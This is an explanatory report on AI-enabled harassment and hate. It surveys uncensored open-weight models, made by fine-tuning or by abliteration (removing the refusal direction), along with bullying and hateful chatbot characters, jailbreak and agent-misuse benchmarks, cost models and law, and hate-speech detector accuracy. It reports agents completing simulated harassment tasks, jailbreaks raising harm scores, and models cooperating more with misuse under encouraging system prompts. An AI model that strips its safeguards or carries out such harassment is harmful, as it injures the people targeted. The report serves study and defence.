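People call an open-weight model "uncensored" when someone has removed most of its refusals. Some makers fine-tune the model on answers that comply with harmful requests, and others merge it with a model that already complies. A third method, abliteration, edits the weights to suppress the particular direction in which the model's activations shift when it refuses.

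Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". By 9 September 2025, 1,303 accounts had posted 8,608 matching repositories (folders that usually hold one model each), about 0.4% of everything on the site. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of these may have been ordinary storytelling models.

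The models had about 43 million recorded downloads, 38 million of them for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular unaltered model. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person, and someone who runs a model on a new rented computer usually downloads it again, so the number of users is probably well below 43 million. But the total leaves out 837 repositories with no download data and any copies that people got elsewhere. Download counts also don't show what people asked the models to write.

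A few accounts supply most of the downloads. The top five accounted for 60.6% and the top 20 for 85.8%. (The article's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65 of them, but the detailed results say five.)

A newer survey, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It counted 3,471 original uncensored models and, separately, 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Until late 2025, makers published about 89 originals a month. Then a new tool reduced the work to a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of accounts producing such models grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

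Published totals differ because they cover different things. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a radio story from May 2026, reports more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) started from a small set of known examples and used machine learning to identify about 11,000 uncensored models, according to 10a Labs. Every count that covers more than one date shows growth, but counting copies along with originals makes the supply look more varied than it is.

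### What the altered models will do

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones with 50 harmful requests, on subjects including fraud, disinformation and stereotypes. GPT-5 judged whether the models had complied, and it agreed with Sokhansanj on 99.7% of the 300 answers he checked. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. One poorly aligned control model, which complied with 39%, raised the unaltered average, and the other four averaged about 14%. The sample favoured large and recent models, so the 80% may not hold for the altered models people download most.

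Compliance rose least for requests for biased or stereotyped content, the category closest to hate speech, so the overall figures probably exaggerate how much removing refusals increases compliance with requests for hate speech. Sokhansanj suggests that the rise was smallest there because people who remove refusals care more about other subjects. Removing refusals also does not necessarily make a model toxic by default, as one of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues tested showed. Most uncensored models would therefore still need a hostile prompt or hostile training data to become abusive chatbots.

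10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 programs that used or recommended uncensored models. About 37% were general-purpose chatbots, and 6% were for sexual role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs classed 25% as openly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. Harassment was not one of the named categories, so the survey does not measure how many programs were built to abuse someone. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the programs and did not measure how often it was wrong.

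### Custom bots and characters

Writing a character takes less skill than altering a model. OpenAI lets users build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by giving them instructions, and publish them in a store. For *GPTRACKER* (2025), Shen, Shen and colleagues searched the store every two weeks from March to October 2024, using the 10,000 most common English words, and collected 755,297 GPTs. A language model scored each one's name, description and suggested opening messages for signs that the GPT broke OpenAI's rules. Two researchers then reviewed the 3,166 with high scores and agreed that 2,051 broke the rules.

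Only 123 of these were in the hate speech category, roughly one in 6,100 of the GPTs collected. They averaged 129 interactions each, about 16,000 in all. Typical words in their descriptions included "insult" and the name of the influencer Andrew Tate, so some may have been joke insult generators.

The true number could be higher, because Shen and colleagues could not see the builders' instructions and would have missed a bot with a friendly name and hostile instructions. They reported 1,804 GPTs to OpenAI, and 1,316 had disappeared from the store two weeks later. Five builders put up replacements after OpenAI removed their GPTs.

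Graphika's *Character Flaws* (2025) looked at five websites where users publish characters, including Character.AI and JanitorAI. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, ran keyword searches for characters active on 31 January 2025. It found more than 10,000 that presented sexualised minors, nearly all of them on one site. Hateful or violent extremist characters were rare, with no more than 50 on any site, out of tens or hundreds of thousands of characters. A keyword search misses characters whose makers avoid the obvious words, so these counts are minimums.

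Some of the hateful characters imitated real extremists, including six that imitated Adolf Hitler. About a dozen were demeaning caricatures of Black or Jewish people, apparently made for users to abuse. In these chats, most of the toxic language may come from the user. Graphika also found characters that abuse their users. In online communities that encourage eating disorders, people make "coaches" that belittle them for eating, and one such bot on Character.AI had more than 15,000 chats. Users ask for this treatment, but it can do them serious physical harm.

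### Popular bullies

Rude characters are very popular, though hateful ones may be rare. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) analysed 2.1 million English opening messages from characters on the site. Lee and Joseph started with creators featured on the home page, then moved on to the accounts those creators followed, and so on. They collected up to five characters from each creator between July 2024 and January 2025.

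The fourth most used character was Alice the Bully, with 259 million chats. Its opening message insults the user and describes Alice bumping into them on purpose. Three others in the top ten also open with an insult or a threat, and the four together account for about half of the top ten's 2.6 billion chats. The other three come from games and anime, and fans already know them as arrogant or villainous, so a rude greeting is part of the fiction. A rude greeting also doesn't show that the rest of the conversation is abusive.

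Toxic relationships were also among the recurring themes, and the opening messages often presented the user as less powerful than the other characters. The sample favours well-connected creators, and the method for identifying themes matched human judgement only 69% of the time. Counting listings can also mislead, because 1.6% of the characters received more than 80% of all interactions. One popular bullying character may matter more than thousands that hardly anyone opens.

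### How the characters answer

Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, tested characters on 16 popular platforms. They took 100 of the most used characters and 100 random ones from each platform. They asked each character 50 questions from a set of 5,000 designed to draw unsafe answers. A judging program rated each answer from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

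On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ordinary models such as GPT-4o. The rates ranged from about 39% on the safest platform to 80% on the least safe. On 13 of the 16 platforms the popular characters were less safe than the random ones, though the difference was statistically significant on only eight. Characters who were villains or criminals were among the least safe.

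These rates cover 16 kinds of harm, including financial advice and privacy, so they do not measure toxic language specifically. The closest measure is the share of unsafe answers that the judge labelled toxic when the question was about something else, which was 7.7% for the platforms and 3.2% for the ordinary models. Wei and colleagues tested the ordinary models without characters, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the characters from that of the platforms' own models.

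Friendly characters can also be dangerous. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), 35.7% of Character.AI's replies to simulated users were harmful. Harm was most common when the bot supported or mirrored a user who expressed a harmful belief or a risky intention. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared three Character.AI characters (a bully, a friend and a therapist) and the companion app Replika in conversations with simulated users in crisis. With two of the users, all four chatbots gave seriously harmful replies in every trial once the user had begun planning.

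### The arguments over unrestricted models

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that fiction needs cruel characters, and Yi and colleagues found that aligned models often play villains badly. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on Character.AI, weighs the risks of intimate conversations with bots against the value of healthy sexual exploration. Models' refusals also hinder researchers who need hostile text for moderation tools, as happened with *ToxiLab*.

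Another argument is that companies should not decide what adults may read or write. Sokhansanj, perhaps unintentionally, illustrates the problem with a test that labels some requests "unsafe" because they conflict with Chinese rules, including rules on social stability. A model that answers them scores as less safe, though many people would regard some of those answers as legitimate speech.

The main argument against these models is that removing refusals affects far more than fiction or politics. In Sokhansanj's test, compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as how to design a phishing message, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Everyone who downloads such a model, including a novelist who wants it to write villains, gets one that will also help a fraudster. If the model runs on a private computer, no company can see a pattern of abuse and close the account.

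Copying makes these models hard to withdraw. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for every original, mostly on other people's accounts. But three accounts made 52% of the copies, so a host could remove many of them quickly. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says these models still exist elsewhere, but does not say how many.

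The strength of the case against altered models depends on what they add to what people can already do. They may add little for insults, because Grok wrote them on request and many ordinary models will do so in character. The main gains for an abuser are privacy and fewer refusals. Altered models add more for fraud or malware, so those risks are a better reason to restrict them than rude language. Giving approved researchers access to unrestricted models would meet the needs of moderation research but would not resolve the objection to company control.

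### Who the rules apply to

Few rules prohibit toxic language in general. Most apply only to certain people or companies, and several depend on whether the abuse is illegal or reaches a real person.

| Rule | Model maker | Person who writes the prompt | Host of the weights | Chatbot platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' usage policies | Sets them | Yes, as a user | No | Yes, if it uses the company's model |
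| Hugging Face's content policy | Yes, if it uploads there | No | Sets it | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | No | Indirectly, through removals | Yes | Yes, if it publishes users' characters |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Rarely | Mostly no | Yes |
| UK Online Safety Act | Not for making a model | Yes, for threats and some other messages | Possibly | Yes, if users share characters or replies |
| Australian online safety law | In some cases | Yes, for serious abuse of a real person | Yes, for the worst material | Yes |
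| US harassment and threat laws | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| US civil liability | Unsettled | Yes | Unsettled | Unsettled |

### Company policies

OpenAI's usage policies ban threats, intimidation and harassment. Google's generative AI policy prohibits hate speech and bullying, but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Anthropic also bans harassment and hateful behaviour. Companies usually penalise violations by cutting off access, which works only while the user depends on the company's service.

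Makers of open-weight models can put conditions on use in the licence. Meta's policy for Llama bans harassment and bullying, but Meta cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that does not restrict how people use them. Llama and Qwen models are among those that people most often alter to stop them refusing requests.

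Hugging Face's content policy prohibits hateful and harassing material, and the company disabled GPT-4chan in 2022. It still hosts thousands of uncensored models, so it apparently does not treat removing a model's refusals as a violation in itself. Some character platforms have changed their rules under pressure. Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, as Lee and Joseph note, after a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old user.

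### European Union

The Digital Services Act applies to companies that store or publish what their users provide, including Hugging Face and any platform that publishes users' characters. Article 16 requires them to let people report illegal content, and Article 6 allows them to be held liable if they know about it and do not act quickly. Other laws determine what is illegal. EU countries must criminalise public incitement to hatred on grounds such as race or religion, but a character that is merely rude is usually legal.

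Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X, must also assess and reduce wider risks. The Commission's investigation of Grok is based on this requirement. A chatbot that talks to one person in private fits the Act less well, because the company's model writes the replies and other people may never see them.

The AI Act applies to companies that make models or offer AI systems, and does not prohibit insults. Article 5 bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. This ban might cover a commercial bot that pushes a vulnerable teenager to starve themselves. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

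The EU AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but this duty mostly does not apply to people who alter those models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training computation, and LoRA and abliteration need far less. The Act's duties for people who use AI systems also exclude purely personal use.

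### United Kingdom

In an open letter of November 2024, the regulator Ofcom explained how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. The Act covers a platform if users can share a chatbot's replies with one another, or can make chatbots that other users can talk to. It treats what a user-made chatbot writes as user-generated content. The platform must deal with illegal content. If children are likely to use the platform, it must also protect them from bullying, abuse, hate and material that encourages eating disorders. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

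A chatbot that talks only to its own user, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography was outside these rules when Ofcom wrote its letter. In February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content. People who send abuse are liable separately. The Act made it an offence to send a message threatening death or serious harm, and the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 covers repeated abuse of one person, whether the sender wrote the words or had a model write them.

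### Australia

Australia's rules apply to more of the supply chain. An industry standard in force since December 2024 covers some generative AI services and, unusually, the sites that distribute models. It targets the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and support for terrorism, so it does not require Hugging Face to remove a model for producing insults. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to shield children from sexual content and from material that encourages self-harm or eating disorders.

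The Online Safety Act 2021 also lets the eSafety Commissioner order the removal of serious abuse aimed at an Australian. The order can go to the platform, the host or the person who posted the abuse. The threshold is high for adult victims, because the material must be menacing, harassing or offensive, and it must be likely that someone intended it to cause serious harm. A toxic model that nobody has used against a real person does not meet this test.

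### United States

The First Amendment protects most hate speech from government punishment, but not true threats or incitement to imminent violence. The federal cyberstalking law, which prosecutors used against James Florence, applies to anyone who repeatedly targets a person with intent to harass or intimidate and causes fear or substantial distress, even if they use a chatbot to do it. Intent may be harder to prove if someone leaves an agent to write its own messages, as the operator in the Shambaugh case claimed to have done. The Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that to convict someone of making threats, prosecutors must prove the speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that the words would seem threatening.

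Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what other people post. A company whose own model writes the abuse has a weaker claim to this protection because it may count as a co-author, but the courts have not settled the question. In the lawsuit over the 14-year-old's death, Character.AI argued instead that the First Amendment protects its chatbots. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground in May 2025, Futurism reports. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling.

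States have begun to regulate companion chatbots. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets people who have been harmed sue. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), also focuses on companionship, minors and emotional harm. These measures apply to companies that run the services, while someone who runs an uncensored model at home is generally subject only to laws on harassment, threats and defamation.

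## What automation adds to abuse: cost, volume and effect on people

People sent each other abuse long before language models existed. A toxic chatbot might make abuse cheaper to produce, increase the amount that people receive, or hurt them more than human abuse does. Each of these could be true without the others, since abuse that is cheap to produce does no harm if nobody reads it.

### What a message costs

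Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out what a language model would save a propaganda office that produces short social media posts. An employee who earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour costs w/L per post. With a model, the employee reviews drafts instead, α times as fast as they could write them, and each draft costs c to generate. Only a share p of the drafts is usable, so a usable post costs

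(w/(αL) + c) ÷ p

and the model saves money whenever this is less than w/L.

Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms. Musser also assumed that workers review the model's drafts 2 to 10 times as fast as they write posts, and that each draft costs 0.06 to 2.4 cents. With values near the middle of these ranges ($5.47 an hour, 15 posts an hour, review six times as fast as writing, and one cent a draft), a post written by hand costs about 36 cents. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, a post written with the model costs about 9 cents, which saves $2.7 million over 10 million posts. Musser's own estimate of the savings, averaged over 10,000 random combinations of values, is $3 million, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. On average, using the model becomes cheaper than writing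 by hand once about 25% of its drafts are usable.

Generation has become much cheaper since 2023, but this has little effect on the total cost. In the middle case, human review accounts for 86% of the 9 cents, so even free generation would only lower the cost to 8 cents. Dropping the review would save far more. Musser thought that most propagandists would keep it because quality and consistency matter to them, but that full automation could work for a campaign whose individual posts need not be good. Bad writing probably matters even less in abuse, because a clumsy insult can still hurt.

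Most harassers aren't paid, so automation saves them time rather than money. Using Musser's middle values, writing 1,000 messages by hand takes about 67 hours, while reviewing enough model-written drafts to get 1,000 usable ones takes about 15. Pasting the same insult 1,000 times is faster still, but a model can vary the messages, which makes them harder to recognise as the work of one person.

The same calculation can compare prompting a hosted model with fine-tuning an open-weight one. A company that hosts a model can ban abusive users, and Musser assumed that each ban would mean half an hour to two hours of extra work for the user. If the company catches one output in 1,000, fine-tuning an equally good open-weight model for $600 becomes cheaper than prompting the hosted one after about 130,000 posts. The $600 figure is out of date. Dawkins and colleagues later paid at most $26 to fine-tune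 a model, and if that were enough, the break-even point would fall to about 5,600 posts. Someone who downloads a ready-made uncensored model pays nothing for training.

Monitoring therefore deters people less when they have an alternative. In Musser's example, the hosted model gives usable text 75% of the time and an open-weight model does so 70% of the time. Even perfect monitoring then costs the propagandist at most about $740,000 of the $3 million saved, because they would switch to the open-weight model if it cost them more.

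Review speed has the most influence on the 25% threshold, but it is also the weakest input. Musser based the range for it on studies of programmers using AI to complete code, not of people checking propaganda or insults.

### Whether agents will do the rest of the work

A harasser must also sign in, find the target's accounts and post. A software agent can do these things unless it refuses. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks for agents, ten in each of 11 categories that include harassment and hate. In one harassment task, the agent has to threaten a fictional man by email, find him on X, reply to his posts and publish his address. The tools are simulated and send no real messages.

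A harm score measures how much of each task the agent completes. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this distinguishes an agent that can complete the task from one that only fails to refuse it. A separate judge checks for a refusal at any point, since some agents take several steps before refusing.

Across all categories, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%. GPT-4o refused 48.9% and scored 48.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. A standard jailbreak raised the harm scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 70%. The models also refused less often as agents than as chatbots. In one comparison, GPT-4o refused 50% of the agent tasks but 73% of similar requests that needed only a written answer.

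These models are now old, and newer ones give mixed results on the same tasks. In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 89% of the harassment tasks and 88% of the hate tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refused 95.5% of all tasks. Five other open-weight models refused less than 7%, but that figure is misleadingly low because of how the researchers tested them. They sent the requests in plain chat, without tools, and searched the answers for typical words of refusal. A model that replied that it had no access to social media was therefore counted as having complied.

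Grok's results depend on the test. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports an AgentHarm answer rate of 14% when the model reasons first and 4% when it does not. For the next version, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 30%, although the same model answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's own chat test. In a separate audit, however, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18% of agent scenarios, compared with 24% for Grok 4.1. The newer model did worse only when the system prompt encouraged misuse, at 32% compared with 20%. xAI attributes this to the model following system prompts more closely.

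Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, where agents operated 27 commercial apps on real phones by reading the screen and tapping. The researchers based the tasks on real violations of Chinese rules, and harassment and abuse made up 38% of the original cases. A person approved every step and stopped the agent before it posted anything harmful. The table shows how often each model refused harassment tasks at the first step, and how many of 50 tasks of all kinds it completed on a phone.

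| Model | Refused harassment | Completed on a phone | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 6% | 204 seconds | 12.1 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | not tested | 229 seconds | 21.1 cents |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 11.5% | 78% | 272 seconds | 3.8 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 86% | 320 seconds | 21.5 cents |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 96% | 89 seconds | runs locally |
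| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 78% | 58 seconds | runs locally |

The first-step figures understate refusals, because some models refused at a later step. GPT-5.4 refused 76% of all 50 phone tasks. GUI-Owl never refused, though when the researchers asked it whether instructions were harmful, it identified 68.8% of them as harmful. The tasks also include some, such as posting views against marriage, that few people outside China would call misuse.

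Sun and colleagues conclude that some agents may already be good, fast and cheap enough for automated misuse at scale. Their figures support this only in part. A person needed 78 seconds per task, which costs about 12 cents at Musser's middle wage, so the American models save little or no money. (The models' real costs are probably lower than the table shows, because each listed cost is exactly 30 times the cost of one step, and 30 was the most steps an agent could take.) GUI-Owl is faster per attempt than a person, but it fails on 22% of tasks, which raises its time to about 75 seconds per completed task. Its main advantage is that it runs on the user's own computer without anyone attending to it.

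For repetitive tasks, such as commenting under many posts, an agent passed if it completed at least two relevant actions. The test therefore doesn't show that an agent could complete hundreds of them.

Some of these tasks involve no toxic language. An agent can mass-report a person's posts, and each report looks like an ordinary complaint. Someone could use these reports, as well as insults, to drive a victim off a platform, and a toxicity classifier would not flag the reports.

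### What people have found in the field

Knowing that an agent is willing to harass someone doesn't tell us much about how often this happens. One early measurement comes from Chirper, a social network where every account is a bot. A user describes a character, and a language model (ChatGPT at the time) then controls what the account posts and whom it follows. Li, Yang and Zhao (2023), in *Are you in a Masquerade?*, collected posts from about 36,700 accounts between April and June 2023 and scored their toxicity with Perspective, using a second classifier for posts in Chinese.

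At a toxicity threshold of 0.5, more than 97% of the content was non-toxic, and more than 99% of accounts were benign. A few accounts produced much of the abuse. Sexual harassment made up 38.5% of the toxic behaviour, threats 21.4%, trolling 13.7% and hatred of a group 6.3%. Since less than 3% of the content was toxic, probably fewer than 2 in every 1,000 posts expressed group hatred.

ChatGPT refused when Li and colleagues asked it directly for racist posts, yet some characters on Chirper wrote them, while thousands of other characters on the same system were harmless. The researchers found this baffling. The characters' descriptions probably made the model less likely to refuse, since experiments with personas at about the same time found that a character description reduced refusals in ChatGPT.

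Chirper is a poor guide to abuse on ordinary social networks. Its users were mostly curious about AI, few had a reason to attack anyone, and no human received the messages. @GrokSet is more relevant because Grok replies to real people on X. Grok, too, was mostly not toxic unless users asked for toxicity or set the tone. But Grok is a labelled account run by a company. Neither study can show how many of the abusive accounts posing as people on X or Facebook use a language model.

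Companies that run models see part of this hidden activity. OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024 and had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The report found that most offenders "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new abilities from OpenAI's models.

Most of the operations OpenAI has described since then were political. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, one of which posted comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. In August OpenAI reported a Russian campaign built around a fake think tank, and in October it reported two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Iranian campaign, which *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Bogus Bylines",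 used invented journalists and mass commenting.

Automated conversation can also harm people through fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam from Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The scam used both an automated chatbot and messages that people wrote with ChatGPT's help. It depended on charming its targets, so a toxic chatbot would have ruined it.

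The case closest to harassment in the same report involved a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user also had it edit status reports on a wider effort against dissidents and critics in China and abroad. OpenAI called that effort large-scale and "resource-intensive", which suggests that it still took many people.

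The reports count networks and describe selected cases, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of machine-written messages is harassment, hate, spam or politics. They are also more likely to include organised groups, which leave patterns across many accounts. A man who uses a chatbot to write cruel messages to a former partner would be hard to detect, and OpenAI would see nothing if he used a model on his own computer. The lack of harassment in these reports is therefore weak evidence that it is rare.

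### Whether distribution is the real limit

A sceptic can reply that writing was never the hard part. Musser acknowledges that maintaining a large set of fake accounts often costs a propagandist more than producing the posts, and the $3 million leaves this out. Suppose that an account costs a dollar and lasts for m messages before the platform bans it. Each message then costs an extra 1/m dollars, however cheaply a model writes it. The table adds this to Musser's middle case. (The dollar is invented.)

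| Messages before a ban | Written by hand | Written with a model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86 cents | 59 cents | 31% |
| 10 | 46 cents | 19 cents | 58% |
| 100 | 37 cents | 10 cents | 72% |

If the platform bans accounts quickly, a language model saves abusers much less, and improving the model further hardly matters. Platforms can therefore limit automated abuse by moderating accounts, even if no detector recognises the text.

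Influence campaigns can also fail to attract much attention. The fake think tank had a website, an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia, and copied academic work, but it appears to have reached relatively small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The Russian operation reported in October still relied on people. It recruited researchers in Latin America, apparently without telling them whom they worked for, and they seem to have produced much of its published material (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

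This limit can change, however. One of the groups in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, so operators are trying to automate distribution as well. Phone agents could help them, because tapping on an app does not produce the browser signals that websites use to detect automation. Some sites also have almost no barrier to posting. 4chan, where Kilcher released his bots in 2022, does not require an account.

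The sceptical argument is strongest for propaganda, which fails if few people see it, and fairly strong for hate campaigns, which need many accounts that look independent. It is much weaker for harassment of one person, where the victim is the audience. A harasser who has someone's email address or can comment on their posts needs only a few accounts, and replacing them is more a nuisance than an expense. Automation may therefore add least to the large campaigns that most of the research covers and most to persistent abuse by one person, which threat reports are least likely to record.

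### What it does to the person who receives it

None of the evidence so far involves an injured person. Other bots received the abuse on Chirper, AgentHarm's victims are fictional, and human reviewers stopped the phone agents before they could send anything. Padhi and colleagues used a program as the victim of their simulated harassment.

Laboratory experiments have tested milder forms of unkindness from machines. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) had people play an online ball-tossing game in which the other players stopped throwing to them. Participants reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower self-esteem, and it made little difference whether they believed the other players were people or knew they were playing with a computer. In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions in a Competitive Game*, Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019)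 had a humanoid robot praise or disparage people as they played a strategy game against it, and those it disparaged played worse.

Being rejected or belittled therefore still affects people who know the sender is a machine. But the experiments were short laboratory sessions that participants could leave. Nobody attacked them for their religion or threatened their children, so the results can't show how large the effect would be after weeks of real abuse.

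Many recipients would not know that a machine was abusing them. When Dawkins and colleagues asked people to tell posts by a fine-tuned GPT-4o from human ones, the participants did little better than guessing. An operator who wants to cause distress also has good reason to hide that the abuse is automated.

How much it helps a victim to know that a program wrote the abuse probably depends on the kind of abuse. An insult hurts partly because somebody meant it, so learning that a program wrote it may make it hurt less. A threat still gives the recipient reason to worry about the person who set up the bot. A false accusation or the disclosure of a home address harms the victim through other people, whatever the victim believes about the author. James Florence's chatbots invited strangers to a woman's house, and those strangers were dangerous to her although she never spoke to the bots.

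The Pew Research Center classes sustained harassment online as severe, along with physical threats, stalking and sexual harassment. In its report *The State of Online Harassment* (2021), 41% of American adults said that they had experienced harassment online, and 25% said that they had experienced a severe form. Pew did not ask whether a person or a program had sent the messages, and it ran the survey before chatbots like ChatGPT were available.

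A program can supply that persistence with almost no effort from its operator, who would otherwise get tired or lose interest. Volume may do a different kind of harm. A hundred hostile messages from what seem to be a hundred people can make it seem that a whole community despises the target, who still has to read, block and report them. Learning that all hundred came from one person's computer could correct that impression, even if it didn't reduce the work. If so, a platform could reduce some of the harm after the messages arrived by telling the target that the accounts were linked. This is an inference from how such campaigns work, and neither laboratory experiment tested it.

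## How well detectors catch machine-written abuse

Platforms can prevent much of this harm by catching abusive messages before anyone reads them. Most toxicity classifiers were trained on human-written posts, so they might not recognise hate speech generated by a language model.

### Which models wrote hate speech

*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on answers from six models about 34 identity groups, including Muslims, women, refugees and people with disabilities. The researchers used six short requests about each group, three asking for something negative and three for something positive or neutral. They gave each model every request three times in plain form and three times inside each of two jailbreak prompts, for a total of 1,836 attempts per model. They labelled the answers themselves and found 3,641 hateful, 4,197 not hateful and 3,178 refusals. They left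 the refusals out of the detector tests.

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and added three newer models. They used GPT-5-mini to label the answers because there were too many to label by hand. In a check of 900 answers, its labels matched people's 87.6% of the time, and its most common mistake was labelling harmless text as hateful. The table shows how many of each model's 1,836 answers counted as hate speech.

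| Model | HateBench | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2-7B | 551 | 857 |
| OPT-6.7B | 310 | 742 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | not tested | 1,253 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not tested | 0 |

The counts for Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT rose by between 24% and 139%, although both teams used the same versions of these open-weight models. The change of labeller probably explains much of the rise, since GPT-5-mini and the human checkers disagreed on 36% of OPT's answers. Differences of a few hundred between models therefore mean little.

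GPT-4's fall from 321 to zero is too large to explain this way, especially since GPT-5-mini tends to overcount hate. OpenAI hosts GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and can change them. By the time of the replication, neither jailbreak prompt worked on GPT-4, and only one still worked on GPT-3.5.

Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023, was asked for something negative in only 918 of its 1,836 attempts, but GPT-5-mini labelled 1,253 of its answers hateful. Even if a fifth of those labels were wrong, about 1,000 hateful answers remain, so the model must sometimes have written hate speech when asked for something neutral or kind, probably because of the jailbreak prompts. The safety training that each company gave its model explains the difference between models better than public weights do, because GPT-OSS is also open-weight and wrote no hate speech. Fine-tuning could still undo that training in GPT-OSS.

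The zeros show only that these prompts failed. If all 1,836 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true rate below about 0.2%. But the attempts reused 18 templates, made from six sentences in three forms, and changed only the name of the group. A model can produce no abuse in response to all 18 and still become abusive when someone gives it a persona or a user's angry posts to imitate. The prompts also asked only for single statements about groups, so they did not test whether a model would bully one person over a long conversation.

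### Detector scores by model and group

Shen and colleagues ran eight detectors on the labelled answers. The table gives F1 scores for the best detector, TweetHate (an open-source classifier trained on tweets), and for two widely used commercial ones. The last column covers comments people wrote on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

| Detector | All models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna | OPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
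| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.949 | 0.731 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.909 | 0.726 | 0.632 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.885 | 0.715 | 0.679 |

All three detectors did better on machine-written text overall than on human comments, so hate speech is not harder to detect just because a model wrote it. Shen and colleagues conclude from the GPT-4 results that detectors lose effectiveness on newer models, but their figures suggest that Perspective was confusing swearing with hatred rather than failing to recognise GPT-4's hate speech. GPT-4 swore in 53% of its non-hateful answers, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and some of these answers were profane compliments. Perspective correctly cleared 81.5% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful answers but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. It wrongly flagged about 390 of GPT-4's answers, more than the 321 hateful answers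 that GPT-4 wrote.

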